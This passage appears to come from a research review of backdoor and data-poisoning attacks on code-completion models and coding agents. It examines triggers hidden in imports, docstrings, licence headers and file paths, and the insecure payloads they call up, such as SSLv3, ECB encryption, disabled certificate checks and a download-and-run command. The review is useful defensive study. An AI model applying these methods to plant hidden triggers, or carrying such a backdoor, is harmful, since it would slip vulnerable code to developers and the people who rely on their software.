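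Docstrings may have contributed to some of the published success rates. The 2024 prompts were unaltered text from real files, so they included any docstring the programmer had written above the point where the file was cut. A direct test would run the same prompts with the original docstring, a paraphrase, an unrelated docstring and no docstring.

As with comments, such a test would need an unpoisoned model for comparison, because code models are built to follow docstrings. HumanEval, a standard benchmark that Yan and colleagues used to check that poisoning had not damaged their models, measures how well a model writes a function from its docstring.

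### Related attacks on code search

The closest experiments are on retrieval-augmented code generation, in which a search component (the retriever) finds code that matches a plain-language request and passes it to the model that writes the answer. The request describes a task much as a docstring does.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) describes attacks that poison the retriever's training. When a request contains a chosen word, such as "file", the poisoned retriever gives a high score to any code that carries a secret mark, such as a particular variable name. Using a single common word as the trigger avoids much of the problem that people word their requests differently, but it also matches requests from all kinds of people. The paper adds that earlier attacks of this type perform poorly in fully automated systems because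 they don't reliably bring the attacker's code to the top of the results.

*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) presents an attack that needs no fixed word and no training. The attacker adds vulnerable code to the collection that the retriever searches, keeping the names and documentation of a harmless version where possible. The code then matches requests with a similar meaning, however the developer words them. Finally, the attacker adds false security claims to the comments or documentation. The documentation helps the retriever find the vulnerable code and makes that code look safe, but it is not a trigger, because the attacker has not trained a backdoor into any model.

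## Import statements

Unlike comments and docstrings, imports are necessary for a program to run. An import statement makes code from a library or another file available under a name:

```python
from flask import render_template
import remi.gui as gui
```

The first line imports Flask's function for filling in web page templates. The second imports a module from Remi, a library for building web interfaces, as `gui`. Later code that uses these names would fail without the imports, so someone cleaning training data can't simply delete them, because the model would learn to write code that doesn't run.

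Imports usually sit near the top of the file, so a model can receive them even if its input includes only the code before the cursor. They also help predict the code that follows. A file that imports `render_template` will probably call it, and the programmer's choice at that point determines whether the page escapes user input.

Attackers can use imports as triggers in three ways. A library import, such as the Flask line, identifies everyone doing a certain task. A project import names a module that belongs to one codebase, so it identifies the people working on that code. An import unrelated to the task or the victim works much like an invented comment.

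### Project imports

Schuster and colleagues attacked their GPT-2 system using the line `import remi.gui as gui`, which appears in many files of the target project, Remi. One of Remi's example programs chooses a version of SSL/TLS, the protocol that encrypts network connections. The payload was SSLv3, an obsolete version that can let an attacker on the network steal login details. The mistake is easy to make because Python has a similar-looking option, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, that selects the newer TLS versions and excludes SSLv3.

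The table shows the probabilities the model gave to its leading suggestions before and after model poisoning.

| Suggestion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `CERT_REQUIRED` | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| `CERT_NONE` | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` | 6.0% | 98.2% |

Two of the clean model's top three suggestions here were not protocol versions, so the attack did not have to overcome a high probability of a secure answer. In four files from other repositories, the average probability of SSLv3 fell from 12.4% to 0.7%.

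However, Remi is a library, so anyone who builds an interface with it, not just Remi's developers, may write the same import and set off the trigger. Four comparison files are too few to measure this effect. The researchers also give `import sqlparse` as an example of a marker for the sqlparse project, but other programs import sqlparse too.

The names of an application's internal modules make a narrower trigger. Two module names, `vj4` and `vj4.util`, together identify 77% of the files in the programming contest platform vj4. Neither appeared in 1,000 files the researchers sampled from other repositories. To find such names, their program collected candidates from the top 15% of each target file and discarded any that also occurred in a sample of other code. It then repeatedly chose the candidate that matched the most files not yet covered. In half of the roughly 200 repositories they examined,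 three names or short stretches of code were enough to cover more than half of the files, even with comments excluded.

Programmers import different things from the same package, so a trigger tied to one exact line would miss many files. Schuster and colleagues therefore copied varied lines containing the module name into the poisoned files. When they added new files to the target, the model suggested the payload even though the new files' import lines had not appeared in the poisoned files. They checked this by hand and gave no success rate, but the result indicates that the model had learned the module name and not just the exact lines.

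Pythia discards comments when it parses code, but it keeps imports. In a larger test of model poisoning against Pythia, the researchers used names and stretches of code as markers for the target repositories. SSLv3 became the top suggestion in 58.2% of cases in the target repositories and 3.3% elsewhere. These figures cover all such markers, not imports alone. The researchers also chose the markers from the same files they tested, so the test doesn't show what happens when developers rename a package and the trigger disappears from their files.

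*Poison with Style* (2026) describes another trigger for attackers who can't edit anyone's prompt. It uses the developer's coding style rather than any particular name.

### Library imports and unrelated imports

The CodeBreaker experiments compared the other two uses, an unrelated import (`import freq`) and the library import each task normally needs, on the three tasks from the comment tests. The next table gives the share of suggestions that were insecure when the trigger was present, averaged over three passes through the training data. These results are for the payload disguised from static analysis. The third column is an estimate, based on the researchers' file counts, of the share of training files with the relevant function call that were poisoned.

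| Task | Library import | Poisoned share of files with the call | Success with library import | Success with `import freq` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web template | `from flask import render_template` | 54% | 34.1% | 37.9% |
| Certificate check | `import requests` | 15% | 5.1% | 31.5% |
| Network server | `import socket` | 60% | 42.6% | 62.4% |

The attack nearly failed with `import requests`. About 760 ordinary training files used that library's download function, compared with 140 poisoned ones, and most of the ordinary files left the certificate check on. CodeBreaker also attributes the result to these ordinary files. The unrelated import had no such competing files and did about as well as the trigger comment, which averaged 34.8% on the same task.

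The library figures are less realistic than they look. As in the comment tests, the researchers put the trigger at the start of the function, but a file that calls `render_template` nearly always imports it at the top already. The triggered prompts therefore probably contained the import twice and the clean prompts once, in its usual place. If so, an ordinary developer's file resembles the clean prompts, which produced the template payload much less often.

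An unrelated import works as a trigger only if someone puts it in the victim's file. An invented comment there doesn't affect how the program runs, but `import freq` stops it with an error if no module of that name is installed. This didn't matter in the experiments because nobody ran the prompts. Even if the module exists, many code checkers report unused imports. The results show that a model can learn an arbitrary import as a trigger, but not that an attacker has good reason to prefer one to a comment.

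### How TrojanPuzzle copies a word from the import

In TrojanPuzzle, the second attack by Aghakhani and colleagues, a library import helps to mark the task and also supplies a word that the attacker has left out of the payload. The complete payload never appears in the training data, so searching the data for it finds nothing.

In the template attack, the missing word is `render`, which appears in both the insecure call and the ordinary import `from flask import render_template`. The poisoned files include many near-identical copies in which a random word, different in each copy, replaces `render` in both the import and the insecure call. Because the word varies, the model learns to copy it from the import into the call. When a developer's file contains the real import, the model copies `render` and completes the insecure call.

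The training loss shows why the model would learn to copy. Suppose each replacement is a single token, chosen evenly from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A model that ignored the import could only guess, and its average loss at that position would be at least

$$-\log\frac{1}{50{,}000}\approx 10.8$$

A model that copied reliably would bring the loss close to zero.

The attack depends on developers' files containing the missing word. Aghakhani and colleagues searched their collection for files that make the secure call and counted how many had a suitable import.

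| Task | Word in the import | Files with the secure call | Files with a suitable import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask templates | `render` | 1,345 | 1,319 (98.07%) |
| Sending files with Flask | `send` | 88 | 77 (87.5%) |
| Loading YAML | `yaml` | 862 | 792 (91.88%) |

Because these shares are high, the attacker rarely has to insert anything, but the import is also of little use for selecting victims, since almost everyone who writes that kind of code uses it.

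On average, TrojanPuzzle produced the payload within ten suggestions for 20.42% of prompts, compared with about 41% for Covert and 42% for the plain attack. With fifty suggestions, TrojanPuzzle reached 38.54%, Covert 54.58% and the plain attack 56.88%. Leaving out part of the payload therefore reduced the attack's success rate by about half at ten suggestions and about a third at fifty.

These averages cover four tasks, including a database query in which the missing part was a pair of quotation marks rather than a word from an import, so they don't measure import triggers alone. Among the import-based tasks, sending files had a much higher success rate than the average. After its best training pass, TrojanPuzzle succeeded for 55% of those prompts, compared with 80% for each of the other two attacks. However, the model sometimes suggested this payload even before poisoning.

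### Does the model really copy?

A model might produce the right word because the word is common in such code, without copying it from the trigger. Rubel and colleagues tested this by putting random tokens into the trigger and checking whether the same tokens appeared in the suggestion. They used licence and copyright text instead of imports, but the copying task is the same.

For the file-sending payload, the 2-billion-parameter model copied the random token in 73% of suggestions. Without the trigger it never produced the token, as expected, since the token was random. With the real trigger text, the same model wrote the insecure call in only 37% of suggestions. The model could copy from the trigger, but often didn't when copying would produce the insecure call.

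Copying can also fail because of small syntax errors. The CodeBreaker paper tested TrojanPuzzle on the network server task, with a trigger comment supplying the missing address. The model often left out the quotation marks that Python requires around the address, so the code could not run. Over three training passes, 1.9% of its suggestions contained a working payload. Counting the malformed payloads would have raised the rate to 21.3%.

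Researchers still use TrojanPuzzle as a benchmark for defences. Gao and colleagues included it among the attacks they traced in 2026, but they used the older CodeGen models and, by default, a text trigger. *AKRASIA* (2026), whose results include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, compares five families of trigger, including comments and dead code (code that has no effect), but has no separate category for imports. It is still unknown how well the strongest current models would learn to copy a payload from an import.

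### The shared-token limit

TrojanPuzzle works only if the trigger and the payload share some text, and the tokenizer affects which text is convenient to use. CodeGen's tokenizer splits `yaml` into `y` and `aml`, so Aghakhani and colleagues left out only `aml`. If the tokenizer treated `yaml` as one token, the model would have been trained to complete a word after `y` but would normally generate the whole word in one step. An attacker who plans around individual tokens therefore benefits from knowing the target's tokenizer, which is often easy to find out because many models reuse an existing one.

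A model may not use a shared token as the attacker intends. Rubel and colleagues tried to make models take a dangerously low iteration count for password hashing from the year in a copyright notice. Their tokenizer splits `2023` into `20` and `23`, and the attack needed only the `20`. The 2-billion-parameter model copied random tokens in 70% of suggestions for this task but produced the low count in 2%. The researchers read the suggestions and found that the larger models tended to write the full number 2023, seemingly treating the year as a unit.

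Many payloads have no suitable trigger that shares a token with them. Rubel and colleagues searched for triggers for seven vulnerabilities, requiring each trigger to appear in a reasonable number of files and have a token in common with the payload. They found none for four of the vulnerabilities. Of the remaining three, the attack on database queries did not work well even with a shared token.

The reviewers of TrojanPuzzle raised the same concern and described the attack as "Not universal". They had asked for an example involving improper input validation, which Aghakhani and colleagues could not provide. The researchers accepted that the attack can't cover every vulnerability, but said they lacked this example because they had found no suitable real code to test. They suggested that an attacker could write artificial examples instead. That would solve the shortage of training files, but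 developers' own files would still have to contain the missing word.

The limit is especially awkward for targeted attacks because the more distinctive an import is, the less likely it is to contain a useful piece of the payload. A library import often shares a word with the payload because both concern the same task, but it does little to single out particular victims. A project-specific import does this well, but a name such as `vj4` has no obvious connection to an insecure protocol version. Rubel and colleagues removed this restriction by teaching the model to turn one token into another, and tested the approach with licence notices.

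### Aliases, order and missing imports

Python programmers can rename a module as they import it. NumPy, for example, almost always appears as `np`. The SSL attack by Schuster and colleagues assumes that the code keeps the name `ssl`, which was true in about 95% of cases in their training corpus. In TrojanPuzzle, a developer who writes `import yaml as y` still supplies the missing text, but the suggested call to `yaml.load` would fail because the file imports the library as `y`. The developer might notice the problem, or might just correct the name and keep the insecure call.

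When the trigger is a project import, the model may have learned a name or a whole line. For example, `from remi import gui` and `import remi.gui as gui` make the same module available, and a model that responds to the name `remi` could react to both. A model that has learned the exact text of one line might miss the other.

The order of imports matters most when the trigger is a block of several lines. Schuster and colleagues allowed markers of up to five lines, and adding one import in the middle or sorting the imports alphabetically can break up such a block. A trigger that is a single module name would survive these changes. TrojanPuzzle also has to work despite some variation, because `render_template` can appear anywhere in a list of names imported from Flask. Aghakhani and colleagues built their poisoned files from only ten originals per task and tested on different files, so the successful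 cases probably did not depend on one fixed arrangement.

In real editing, the import may not exist yet, because many programmers write a function first and add the import when the editor reports an unknown name. The TrojanPuzzle tests could not capture this because their prompts came from finished files. Suppose, as an invented example, that 98% of finished files contain the needed import, but only 70% of those already had it when the developer reached the call. The word would then be available about 69% of the time. A fill-in-the-middle model would not help in the other cases, because the import would not be anywhere in the file.

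In a new file in a targeted project, the prompt also lacks the module's name until the developer types the first project import. The name might still reach the prompt if the editor adds snippets from other open files that include it.

An import statement can also be the payload when the model writes it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that teaches a model to import `bs5` instead of `bs4`, a popular library for reading web pages. An attacker could publish a malicious package named `bs5` and wait for developers to install it. The attack altered 200 of 20,000 training examples, none of them about web scraping, yet it succeeded in 98% of tests on web-scraping tasks.

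## Licence notices, author lines and other file headers

Source files often open with text about the file itself, before any working code. This invented header shows the usual parts:

```python
# -*- coding: utf-8 -*-
# Copyright (c) 2024 Example Robotics Ltd.
# License: see license.txt
"""
robotarm.network
~~~~~~~~~~~~~~~~
"""
__author__ = "dana@example.com"
```

The first line declares the file's character encoding. Python 3 assumes UTF-8 without it, but many text editors insert it automatically. The next two lines give the owner and the terms of use. The docstring names the project and the module. The last line stores the author's address in a variable that the program rarely uses.

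Headers identify people because developers copy them from file to file with little change. A header also stays the same whatever the file does, which lets an attacker target one company or project across many programming tasks. However, a licence notice has no connection with encryption or web templates, so the model has to learn an arbitrary link between the notice and a call that may come hundreds of lines later.

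### How much of a project a header covers

Schuster and colleagues give Google's copyright line and one developer's "Written by" line as examples of text that identifies a target. Their clearest case is Sugar Tensor, a library that makes the machine learning framework TensorFlow easier to use. Most of its files begin by setting `__author__` to the same e-mail address. That line appears in 92% of the project's files and in none of 1,000 files sampled from other repositories.

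Few projects are so uniform. The researchers ran their search for identifying text, described earlier for imports, on more than 200 repositories. The table shows the approximate share of repositories in which three passages, each up to five complete lines long, were enough to cover over half the files.

| Text the search could use | Comments allowed | Comments excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Names and passages | 60% | 50% |
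| Passages only | 40% | 30% |

Allowing comments added about ten percentage points, while allowing names, such as those of a project's own modules, added about twenty. This comparison understates the value of headers, because an `__author__` line is code and is counted whether or not comments are allowed. Even with text of any kind allowed, three pieces left at least half the files uncovered in about 40% of the repositories.

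The researchers attacked only repositories where up to three pieces of text covered at least 75% of the files, and they tested only files that contained the identifying text. Estimating the effect on a whole project therefore requires multiplying the success rate by the coverage. If a header covers 92% of the relevant files and the attack succeeds in 73% of those, it succeeds in about 67% of all relevant files.

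### The basicRAT and NetEase cases

Two of the three case studies by Schuster and colleagues used file headers as triggers. Both targeted projects encrypt data with AES, and the attack aimed to make the model suggest the insecure ECB mode. The researchers trained the GPT-2 system directly on poisoned files.

basicRAT is a small program for controlling another computer remotely, written for research. Its identifying text contains no name at all. It consists of the encoding declaration, a blank line and a comment line with nothing after the `#`. About 10% of the training files had the declaration, but only about 0.1% of sampled files had the whole pattern. The spacing therefore did most of the work of identifying the project.

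Each file in NetEase, a tool for downloading music, starts with a docstring that gives the project and module names above a row of tildes. The researchers put lines like these into their poisoned files.

| Project | Identifying text | Probability of ECB before | Probability of ECB after |
|---|---|---|---|
| basicRAT | Encoding line, blank line, empty comment | 2.4% or 3.8% | 100.0% |
| NetEase | Project name in the module preamble | 3.8% | 100.0% |

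The paper gives two different starting figures for basicRAT, but the difference is small compared with the rise to 100%. An attack with no identifying text also raised ECB to 100% in both projects, so the header did not make the attack stronger. It was meant to keep the payload out of other people's suggestions, and it did so in the few outside files the researchers checked.

These probabilities apply to the first place in a file where the programmer chooses a mode. After that, the model generally repeats that choice. basicRAT sets the mode once for encrypting and once for decrypting, so a programmer who accepts ECB the first time will probably see it suggested again.

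Planting such a backdoor through published files was harder. For targeted data poisoning of the GPT-2 system, the researchers repeated the identifying text 11 times in each poisoned file, with one to five lines between repetitions, whereas a real file has one header. In their larger study, which used names as well as headers, data poisoning made ECB the top suggestion in 49.5% of cases in the targeted projects, compared with 73.6% for model poisoning. Data poisoning also affected suggestions in other projects much more.

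### An author's address in a later model

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the Sugar Tensor author line on the CodeGen model with 350 million parameters. The payload was the unsafe way of sending files to a web user. They put the line in a docstring at the start of every poisoned file, and also included the original files in the training set. They added the same line to their 40 test prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that produced the payload at least once in fifty suggestions. The author-line results are from after three passes through the training data.

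| Attack | Without an author line in the attack | With the author line |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, payload in ordinary code | 80% | 75% |
| Covert, payload in docstrings | 80% | 70% |
| TrojanPuzzle, part of the payload missing | 77.5% | 45% |

The plain attack lost two prompts out of 40, Covert lost four and TrojanPuzzle lost 13. After one pass, the three attacks had performed about equally well with the author line, averaging 80.83%, so TrojanPuzzle weakened as training continued. It also required the model to learn the most, because the model had to copy a word from an import as well as respond to the author line.

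The researchers report no results for the same poisoned models without the author line in the prompt, which is a serious gap. In their earlier experiment, the programming task alone triggered the payload in about 80% of prompts, so a model unaffected by the address could have produced much the same figures for the plain attack. The original files, which pair secure code with the absence of the address, should have discouraged this, but only a test without the line could show whether they did. The experiment shows that the attack still works when an author line is present, but not that it depends on the line.

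### Turning a header word into a payload word

Rubel and colleagues tested headers in much more detail, both with and without the trigger. They wanted to keep part of the payload out of the training files, as TrojanPuzzle does, but without needing a trigger that contains the missing part. Their method relies on how a model represents words.

A language model stores each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in space. Subtracting one token's point from another's gives a direction and a distance. Let $\phi(t)$ be the embedding of token $t$, let $t_o$ be a token in the header, and let $t_b$ be the token missing from the payload. The researchers compute the difference

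$$d=\phi(t_b)-\phi(t_o)$$

and use it to define a rule that turns any token into another:

$$M(t)=\text{the token whose embedding is nearest to }\phi(t)+d$$

In the paper's illustration, the header contains `txt` and the payload is a call to `send_file`, so the rule has to turn `txt` into `file`. It does this by adding $d$, which is defined so that adding it to the point for `txt` gives the point for `file`.

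In each poisoned file, a random word replaces `txt` in the header, and the call contains the word that the rule produces from it. If the header has `tab`, for example, the call might be `send_base`, a function that doesn't exist. When a developer's file contains the real header with `txt`, a model that has learned the rule writes `file` and completes the insecure call.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with `txt` at $(1,1)$ and `file` at $(4,2)$, so $d=(3,1)$. If `tab` is at $(2,4)$, adding $d$ gives $(5,5)$. There may be no token at exactly that point, but if `base` is at $(5.1,4.8)$ and no other token is closer, the rule turns `tab` into `base`. The small gap between $(5,5)$ and `base` makes the rule less regular and therefore harder to learn.

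Real embeddings are much harder to work with. The smallest CodeGen model uses 1,024 numbers per token, and its tokens are so thinly spread that the nearest token to almost every shifted point was `file` itself, so the rule would have put the real payload into nearly every poisoned file. The researchers avoided this by compressing each embedding to 50 numbers, keeping the directions in which tokens differ most.

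TrojanPuzzle is the special case in which $d$ is zero and each word stays the same. With other values of $d$, any header can in principle supply any missing word, so an attacker can choose the header that best identifies the victims and choose the payload separately. The new method let Rubel and colleagues test the four types of vulnerability for which they had found no shared word.

The attacker needs some knowledge of the model's embeddings, but not an exact copy. The researchers used the smallest model's embeddings to build the poisoned files for all three sizes, and some attacks worked on the larger models too. They expect embeddings to differ little between code models, but they tested only the CodeGen family.

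### Results for each header

The main experiments used CodeGen models with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters, with 2% of the training files poisoned. These roughly 8,400 files were made from 40 originals, and one in seven was left unchanged. The tests used 120 prompts, or 91 for password hashing, with ten suggestions for each. The table gives the share of suggestions that contained the payload when the header was present. "Copy" means the header and payload share a word, and "map" means the model has to turn one word into another.

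| Header | Method | Payload | 350 million | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache licence | Copy | Unsafe file sending | 66% | 37% | 67% |
| Copyright line, year 2023 | Copy | Low iteration count for password hashing | 68% | 2% | 19% |
| MIT licence | Copy | Unsafe database query | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| GPL line | Map | Unsafe file sending | 64% | 77% | 73% |
| GPL line | Map | ECB encryption mode | 57% | 69% | 13% |
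| GPL line | Map | Unsafe YAML loading | 41% | 14% | 12% |
| GPL line | Map | No certificate check | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| GPL line | Map | Low iteration count for password hashing | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| GPL line | Map | Unescaped web template | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The GPL line is a one-line comment that names version 3 of the GNU General Public License and refers the reader to `license.txt`. Without the header, the same models produced the payload in 0% to 12% of suggestions. The 12% figure was for ECB on the largest model, where the header made practically no difference (13% with it).

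The payload matters a great deal, since the same GPL line gave results from 0% to 77%. The template payload, which allows cross-site scripting, failed at every size. Rubel and colleagues attribute this to the payload being rare code for a common task, and Aghakhani and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their own difficulties with it. The certificate payload has the same problem but had a slight effect.

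The copyright-line results fell from 68% on the smallest model to 2% and 19% on the larger ones, also because of a problem with the payload. The larger models tended to write the whole year from the copyright line as the iteration count, instead of just its first two digits. They could still use the copyright line as a trigger, since they copied random words from the same position in 70% and 75% of suggestions.

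The mapping attack on password hashing failed for a different reason. Many of the words the rule would naturally produce were small numbers, which a static analysis tool would have flagged in the poisoned files, so the researchers used less accurate matches. This made the rule harder to learn.

The MIT licence shares the fragment `ify` with the payload, through the word "modify" in the licence and the database function `mogrify` in the payload. But the secure version of the code also calls `mogrify`, passing the user's input separately instead of inserting it into the query text. On the smallest model, the payload appeared in 6% of suggestions with the licence and 4% without it, so the attack had little if any effect. The researchers did not run the random-word test here, so it is unclear whether the model failed to copy from the licence or failed to learn the payload.

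Rubel and colleagues also applied a demanding statistical test to the per-suggestion results. They counted a prompt with the header as insecure only if at least seven of its ten suggestions contained the payload, whereas two were enough for a prompt without the header. Six of the 18 combinations of payload and model size in the mapping attack passed this test: file sending at all three sizes, ECB on the two smaller models and YAML loading on the smallest.

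### Did the models learn the rule?

A high success rate does not prove that a model learned to add vectors. The poisoned files also teach it to begin the insecure call whenever the header is present. After writing `send_`, it might continue with `file` because `send_file` is a common function in ordinary code. The header would still act as a trigger, but the particular word inside it would not matter.

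The random-word test could separate these explanations, because a model that had learned the rule would turn an unfamiliar word in the header into the matching unfamiliar word in the call. Rubel and colleagues report this test only for the copying attacks. The ECB results are some evidence that the rule matters, since the two smaller models wrote ECB in 57% and 69% of suggestions even though CBC is the more familiar ending in most encryption code. The file-sending results are the highest, but they are much weaker evidence about the rule.

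The outcome for a developer is the same either way, but the distinction matters for judging how widely the method applies. If success depends on the model predicting a familiar ending, the attack should work mainly for payloads that already occur in ordinary code, which would fit the failure of the template payload.

### Do models ignore common licence text?

Preliminary tests of the copying attack led to the suspicion, mentioned earlier, that models have learned to ignore very common comments. A plausible reason is that the same licence text appears above web applications, games and scientific programs, so it gives little help in predicting any particular line further down.

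For the main experiments, the researchers improved the poisoned files by sometimes keeping the original word beside the random one. They then tried three shares of poisoned files on the smallest model:

| Share of training files poisoned | Apache licence: with / without | Copyright line: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 13% / 12% | 32% / 1% |
| 1% | 64% / 7% | 65% / 0% |
| 2% | 66% / 5% | 68% / 0% |

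At a poisoning rate of 0.2% (about 840 files), the Apache licence did not work as a trigger. A model trained only on clean data produced the file-sending payload in 5% of suggestions without the licence, so poisoning had made the payload more common but had not tied it to the licence. At 1% (about 4,200 files), the licence made a large difference. If the model had learned to ignore the licence text, this many poisoned files were enough to reverse that.

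The copyright line already worked at 0.2%, although it is about as common in the training data as the Apache licence, so a header's frequency can't be the whole explanation. The two attacks also had different payloads, and the clean model sometimes wrote the insecure file-sending call but almost never wrote the low iteration count.

The much rarer GPL line did better than the Apache licence with the file-sending payload on both larger models, even though the researchers consider the mapping harder to learn than copying. This fits the idea that models respond less to common headers, but the attacks also differ in method. A cleaner experiment would keep the payload and method fixed and vary how often the header appears in ordinary files.

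Developers of newer models sometimes remove headers before training. *OpenCoder* (2024) reports that over 15% of code files begin with a copyright notice, and its pipeline deletes these notices because they are repetitive and irrelevant to coding. *Steel-LLM* (2025) describes one step that removes only notices containing the word "copyright" and another that removes e-mail addresses. Removing e-mail addresses would delete the distinctive part of Sugar Tensor's author line, but neither step would affect basicRAT's encoding line and empty comment.

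As with docstring triggers, removing the header leaves a complete payload in the training data. But in a mapping attack, it leaves only a call to a function such as `send_base`, with nothing nearby to explain the odd name, so the model can no longer learn the rule from that file.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a dataset that excludes code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require modified versions to keep the same terms. But the pipeline looks for licences mainly in repository records, licence files and readmes, and applies what it finds to the source files stored with them, so it isn't designed to catch every GPL line in those source files. Rubel and colleagues' training data had also been filtered for permissive licences, yet a small fraction of its files still contained the GPL line.

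### Distance from the header to the payload

Real licence notices are at the top of the file, but in a long file a notice there would not fit in CodeGen's 2,048-token context window together with the security-relevant call. Rubel and colleagues therefore inserted the notice at a random suitable place within the 150 lines before the payload, preferably outside any function or class. They did the same in the test prompts, and acknowledge that some of these positions are unrealistic.

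The results therefore show what happens when the header is in the model's context, but not how often that occurs in real files. At ten tokens per line, a 2,048-token context holds about 200 lines, so it would not include a notice on line 1 when a developer is working on line 600.

Schuster and colleagues provide some evidence that identifying text can act as a trigger from further away. When poisoning the model, they put the insecure choice within five lines of the identifying text, but in the larger study they tested it at random places in the targeted files. ECB still became the top suggestion in 73.6% of cases, so the model had not learned to respond only when the two were close together. An untargeted attack reached 100%. Part of the gap may come from files in which the identifying text fell outside the context window, which is 1,024 tokens in standard GPT-2.

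Longer windows remove this limit for many files. Mellum's 8,192 tokens would hold about 800 lines at the same rate, so the developer on line 600 would be affected. But an editor also has to fit the code after the cursor and snippets from other files into the window. If it left half the window for the code before the cursor, that half would hold about 400 lines, and the notice would again be cut off. Half of a 128,000-token window would hold about 6,400 lines, more than most source files contain.

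The model may not use the header even if it fits in the context window. More text would separate the notice from the call, and snippets from other projects could bring in their own headers. Models may also need training on long inputs. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a later training phase meant partly to improve the model's understanding of long contexts, after an initial phase based on individual files and code-related web pages. It is an open question whether a link between a header and a call, learned over short distances, would hold over thousands of tokens in such a model.

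Recent research has done little to answer this question, and Gao and colleagues were still using CodeGen, with its short context window, in 2026. *Poison with Style* used much newer models, including Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, but its trigger was the formatting of the developer's code. Formatting runs through the whole file, so the model can detect it even when the top of the file is missing. In that study, fixed triggers succeeded less often than formatting and led to more insecure suggestions when the trigger was absent.

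## File paths, repository names, dates and other added context

Unlike a licence notice, which anyone who opens the file can read, a file's path is not part of its contents. A model sees the path only if the training pipeline or the editor adds it before the code. The same is true of repository names, the current date and the list of tools an assistant can use. A backdoor could depend on any of these, even if the file itself contains nothing unusual.

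Researchers have used paths, file names and tool lists as triggers in coding agents, which carry out whole tasks by running commands. Nobody appears to have published a test of a path or repository name as a trigger in a code completion model. The argument that path triggers could work in these models is based on how developers format the training data.

### Metadata in the training format

*StarCoder* (2023) describes an open code model whose training files could begin with the repository name, the file name and a range for the repository's number of GitHub stars, each included with a probability of 20%. For the next version, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that the repository name and file paths were included with a probability of 50%, so that the model could also work without them. The developers also grouped files from the same repository in random order, so one training example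 could contain several paths.

Recent models use similar formats. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a recipe for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, removes one possible trigger by stripping out licence headers but adds another by putting the repository name and path above each file. *Seed-Coder* includes 74 million code changes in its training data. For each change, the model receives the project's directory structure and predicts the affected file paths and the new code.

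*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a general language model that receives a line of metadata before each training text, giving its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict this metadata as well as the text. After that, the developers left the metadata out of the loss:

$$L=-\sum_{t>|M|}\log p(s_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

Here $s$ is the whole sequence and $|M|$ is the length of the metadata at its start. The model no longer learns to write the metadata, but every prediction can still depend on it. Leaving a file path out of the loss would therefore not stop the path from becoming a trigger.

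### Why a directory name could act as a trigger

File paths help a model predict code. A file called `auth/passwords.py` probably contains password hashing, and one in a `payments` directory probably contacts an outside service. If an attacker publishes projects in which files under `payments` turn off the certificate check, while similar files elsewhere leave it on, a model trained on them could associate the insecure setting with the directory name, as it would with a comment.

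Many companies have a directory called `payments` or `auth`, so a trigger based on one of these names would select a type of code rather than a particular victim. A repository name is more specific, especially GitHub's full repository name, which begins with the owner's account name. *StarCoder*'s developers removed e-mail addresses from the training code but left usernames, because their detector often confused usernames with other text, such as parts of paths.

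A program that deletes comments, docstrings and dead code would not remove a path trigger, because it works on the contents of each file and the path is stored separately. The training pipeline can add the path after cleaning. However, whoever trains the model can leave out all paths without changing any code. Sapronov and Glukhov (2025), in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, found that training on single files remained highly effective compared with training on whole repositories, but they did not test removing paths.

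The training format also makes the attack harder. If the pipeline shows the path only half the time, about 80 of 160 poisoned files would appear without their trigger and train the model to write the payload regardless of the path. In the certificate task described earlier, about 15% of the files with the relevant call were poisoned. If their trigger had been the path, about 15% of the examples without a visible path would still have contained the payload, which could raise the false trigger rate.

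Removing duplicates may also hinder the attacker. *StarCoder*'s pipeline compared files by their contents and removed near-copies. It could remove one of two almost identical files in different directories, and the training data would then lack the contrast that ties the payload to the path.

The editor also has to send the path when the developer asks for a suggestion. In the Zed prompt from Lyu and colleagues, only the recently viewed code comes with its full path, while the edit history and the code around the cursor have just a file name. A developer who looked at a file in `payments` and then moved to another directory might still send the trigger. The trigger could also be missing while the developer is working in `payments`, if the prompt contains only the current file's name.

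### A path trigger in command-line agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the data. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that write terminal commands. The trigger was any path containing `anthropic`, and the payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

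The strongest attack used documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a commit message (a short description of a code change) that mentioned a path and the command it supposedly ran. The table shows the results after all training, averaged over three runs, and includes results for a trigger that was a rare string of punctuation. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each prompt.

| Model size | Path: share of responses | Path: share of prompts | Rare string: share of responses | Rare string: share of prompts |
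|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The model evidently learned something more general than the specific paths in the poisoned documents. After the first stage of agent training, the largest model produced the payload for 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from those documents.

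But the tests don't show how much of the effect came from the path, because the two halves of the table differ in the type of task as well as the trigger. The prompts with paths were setup requests. The example in the paper asks the agent to use a "remote setup script", and downloading and running a script is a natural response to that. For the rare-string test, Hu and colleagues excluded download and installation requests because such tasks could act as triggers on their own.

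Models without poisoning never produced the payload, and poisoned models almost never produced it for ordinary terminal tasks. Neither of these checks kept the setup request and changed only the path, so the poisoned models might have been responding to the request, the path or both.

Even if the path was responsible, the trigger could affect people outside the target company. Anthropic's Python package installs into a folder called `anthropic`, so the name also appears in paths on its customers' machines.

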